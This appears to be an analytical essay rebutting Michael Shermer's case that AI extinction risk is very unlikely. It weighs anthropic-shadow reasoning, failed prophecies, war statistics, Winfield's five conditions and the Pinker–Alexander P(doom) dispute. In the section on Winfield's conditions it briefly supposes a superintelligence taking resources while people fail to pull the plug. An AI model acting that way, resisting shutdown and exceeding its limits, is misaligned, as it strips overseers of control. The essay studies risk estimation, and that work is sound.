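If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who looks up how such predictions have turned out will therefore find that none came true, whether the danger was tiny or enormous. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes leave observers. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes the problem for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Researchers estimate these risks from how often such events have happened, and the paper argues that this method systematically underestimates the disasters that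 leave no observers.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he points out that humanity's long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, because it would be much less likely if they were common. This makes human history unlike a fishing net with six-inch holes, which catches only longer fish and so shows nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. He imagines a world where every supervolcanic eruption is fatal and each generation faces the same unknown chance of one. Someone born after a great many generations should conclude that the chance is close to zero, just as someone who has seen a coin land tails a thousand times should conclude that heads is unlikely.

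Thomas's argument is persuasive, and it rescues part of Shermer's. But on this view the evidence comes from the years people have survived, not from the number of prophets who were wrong. If a thousand preachers predict that the world will end in the same year and it doesn't, we learn no more about the danger than if only one had predicted it.

The record for natural hazards is long, since our species has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for about 300,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from such causes had been above roughly 1 in 100,000, people would have had less than a 5% chance of surviving this long.

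Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years is (1 − *p*)^80, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. At the usual 95% confidence, 80 years without a catastrophe therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7%. At a yearly risk of 3.7%, humanity would have roughly a 2% chance of getting through a century without one. The four years since the release of ChatGPT rule out only yearly risks above 53%, and nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence.

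These figures are upper limits, not estimates. People rule out a 53% yearly chance that ChatGPT would end the world because of what they know about ChatGPT, not because of how many years have passed without a catastrophe. The risk from more powerful AI also has to be judged from knowledge of the AI rather than a count of years. Thomas notes that researchers have little evidence to use when a catastrophe would be of a new kind.

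### The people who predict doom

Failed predictions are evidence about the people who make them and the reasoning they use. If a forecaster has announced disaster five times and been wrong each time, it is sensible to discount the sixth. Shermer opens his 2017 article for *Skeptic* with a list of supposedly existential threats that includes nuclear war, overpopulation, nanotechnology, ISIS and Donald Trump. *Don't Pause AI Research*, an article in Reason, cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and a 1970 forecast by S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution that 75% of animal species would be extinct by 2000. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares predictions of AI doom to failed Christian prophecies and concludes that the AI predictions deserve less trust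 than climate scientists' warnings, though it accepts that AI is a risk.

The right discount depends on which predictions are comparable. Ehrlich and Ripley were badly wrong, but neither was predicting human extinction. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did predict it in 1963, putting the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. That still gave survival one chance in four, so humanity's survival is only weak evidence against him. Preachers who expected God to end the world were not reasoning about technology.

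The record is short if it includes only predictions that technology would destroy humanity. Torres (2026) writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for nearly all of Western history, virtually everyone believed humanity was indestructible. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds little fear of technological collapse before the twentieth century. Its nearest example is the "coal question", the worry that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but this made almost no impression on the public.

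A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because people acted on the warning. Scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments banned the chemicals. Anyone whose prediction fails can claim this, so each case needs evidence. But Shermer cannot count every averted disaster against the people who warned of it, especially as his own argument about AI relies on people noticing danger and responding.

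In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes that some of those who take imminent superintelligence seriously have impressive forecasting records. That doesn't make them right about extinction, but it makes them harder to dismiss along with the preachers.

### The record of war

Shermer claims that a smaller share of people now die in war. Pinker made the fuller case in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), and statisticians have argued about it since.

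Wars vary greatly in size. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in all the wars between states since 1823. Human height varies much less, so adding the tallest person in the world to a crowd of a thousand would barely change the crowd's average. Statisticians call data like the war record heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. An average taken over a quiet period will therefore usually be too low.

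Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied wars over the past 2,000 years. They allowed for errors in old chronicles and capped a war's possible death toll at the world's population. They estimated that the true average death toll was considerably higher than the average of the recorded wars, and they found no trend in the time between the largest wars.

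In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset asked whether the relative peace since 1945 could be luck. His models, fitted to the wars between 1823 and 2003, assume that the underlying risk of war never changes, yet they quite often produced long quiet periods like this one. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

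In *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012), Pinker had already replied to an earlier essay by Taleb. He pointed out that his book discusses heavy tails at length and says that a very destructive war is still possible. His claim that violence had declined was about the past, and would stay true even if a terrible war broke out tomorrow. Clauset's result also does not rule out a real improvement, because very large wars are so rare that the risk could have fallen a good deal since 1945 without anyone being able to detect it yet. Clauset accepts that his findings do not disprove the proposed causes of the peace.

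Pinker's reply works as a defence of his history, but Shermer also uses the record to forecast. Shermer's figure for the share of people who die in war may be correct, but it is consistent with a wide range of probabilities for a war larger than any on record, even though we have two centuries of usable data on war, compared with only a few years on AI.

### Five conditions in a row

Winfield's list of five conditions looks reassuring because multiplying probabilities makes them smaller, but how much smaller depends on how likely each condition is. If each has a 50% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is about 3%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%. Winfield concludes that the risk is improbable, but neither he nor Shermer estimates the individual probabilities.

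Long lists can mislead even professional forecasters. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One unlikely event does not prove that a forecast was bad, but Silver's calculation treated the stages as independent, even though a candidate who had survived the first few was likely to be strong enough to survive the next.

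Winfield's conditions are connected in the same way. The chance that people fail to pull the plug has to be estimated for a world where a superintelligence already exists and is taking resources, not for a technician switching off a server today. One condition, that the AI fully understands how it works, may also be unnecessary for it to improve itself, since engineers regularly improve AI systems they do not fully understand. Other routes to catastrophe, such as someone using AI to make a pathogen, do not require self-improving AI.

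Pinker makes the same kind of argument. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that people who worry about AI extinction build a chain of abstract reasoning by adding "one dubious assumption after another". That is a fair complaint against anyone who is nearly certain of doom. Yudkowsky has written that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under present conditions is that everyone dies. For Winfield's five conditions to make him 95% sure of that, each would have to be about 99% likely. A 10% risk is much easier to defend, because the conditions would have to average only 63%.

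### The cost of waiting

Shermer rejects the precautionary principle, arguing that nobody can prove a technology will never do harm, that warnings cause needless public alarm, and that a pause in AI research would delay life-saving drugs and other benefits.

Shermer is right that nobody can prove a technology harmless. A strict precautionary principle would forbid even the pause in AI development, since nobody can prove that delaying new medicines is harmless. But regulators rarely demand such proof. They ask drug companies for trial results good enough to justify selling a drug, and they could ask AI companies for comparable evidence.

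Alarm does have drawbacks, as Pinker also argues in *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes and disputes. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey does not show that warnings made anyone selfish, and how much the drawbacks of alarm count against it depends on whether the alarm is needless.

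Shermer's best objection to a pause is the loss of medical benefits, and a rough calculation helps show how strong that objection is. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives on average, because more than eight billion people are alive. He was explaining why mathematicians should work on AI safety, but the same arithmetic applies to a pause. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would soon produce treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, a one-year pause would result in six million more deaths. The pause would save lives overall only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

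Shermer's concern about new drugs is legitimate, because a pause that made no difference to the risk would kill people by delaying those drugs. But even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would be enough to justify a pause. The reduction needed would be smaller still if future generations counted, because extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. A government can also end a pause that turns out to be a mistake.

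Steady progress does not make up for a small risk of ruin. Suppose that life improves by 1% every year, as Kelly imagines, and that each year also carries a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that permanently ends this progress. After a century without such a catastrophe, people would be about 2.7 times better off, but the chance of avoiding one for that long is only 0.995^100, or about 61%.

People living in such a world would probably not notice the danger. They would have a 67% chance of getting through the first 80 years without a catastrophe, and could then point to an unbroken record of improvement.

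### Pinker, Alexander and the odds of extinction

All these calculations require an estimate of the risk, and in the autumn of 2026 Pinker argued with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, about whether anyone can provide one. Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport, and suggested that bets be on predictions people can verify. He also repeated his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous.

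The economist Tim Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* why predictions of human extinction are hard to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock scores forecasters by having them make a precise prediction with a deadline and then waiting, but nobody would be left to confirm a prediction that everyone will die. Tetlock is now involved in a project that asks AI forecasters about disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people can observe the smaller ones and may learn something about the larger ones. This approach makes better use of past events than Shermer's does, though in heavy-tailed data small events can be a poor guide to the largest.

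People can also check predictions about what AI will be able to do, and *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews Pinker's. In 2022 Alexander said that larger models would get past failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did the addition easily, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. If failed predictions discredit the people who make them, as Shermer's zero percent claim implies, these count against Pinker. They don't show that AI will kill anyone, since a model can become very good at mathematics and remain harmless.

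In November Pinker returned to the subject in a much longer essay, where he reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at one in five and at one in three. Hollis Robbins's satire on the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". He had argued in *Enlightenment Now* that because nobody can rerun history thousands of times and count the outcomes, a probability for a unique event mostly reflects how confident the assessor feels.

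The published estimates do look rough. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Harford reports. Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The AI forecasters in Tetlock's project put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. These figures cover different disasters over different periods, so averaging them would be a mistake.

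We can't tell from the historical record which estimate is right either. Hubinger's 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, and the forecasters' 5% by 2050 is about 0.2% a year. Eighty years without a catastrophe is compatible with both rates.

Pinker's objection applies to low estimates too. If "one in five" expresses a mood, so do "preposterous" and Winfield's "improbable". When Shermer interviewed Pinker on his podcast on November 27, one question was where the precise-sounding estimates of extinction risk come from. Alexander's come largely from judgement. Shermer's "very unlikely" does too, because neither the failed prophecies nor Winfield's list implies a low probability without further assumptions about AI.
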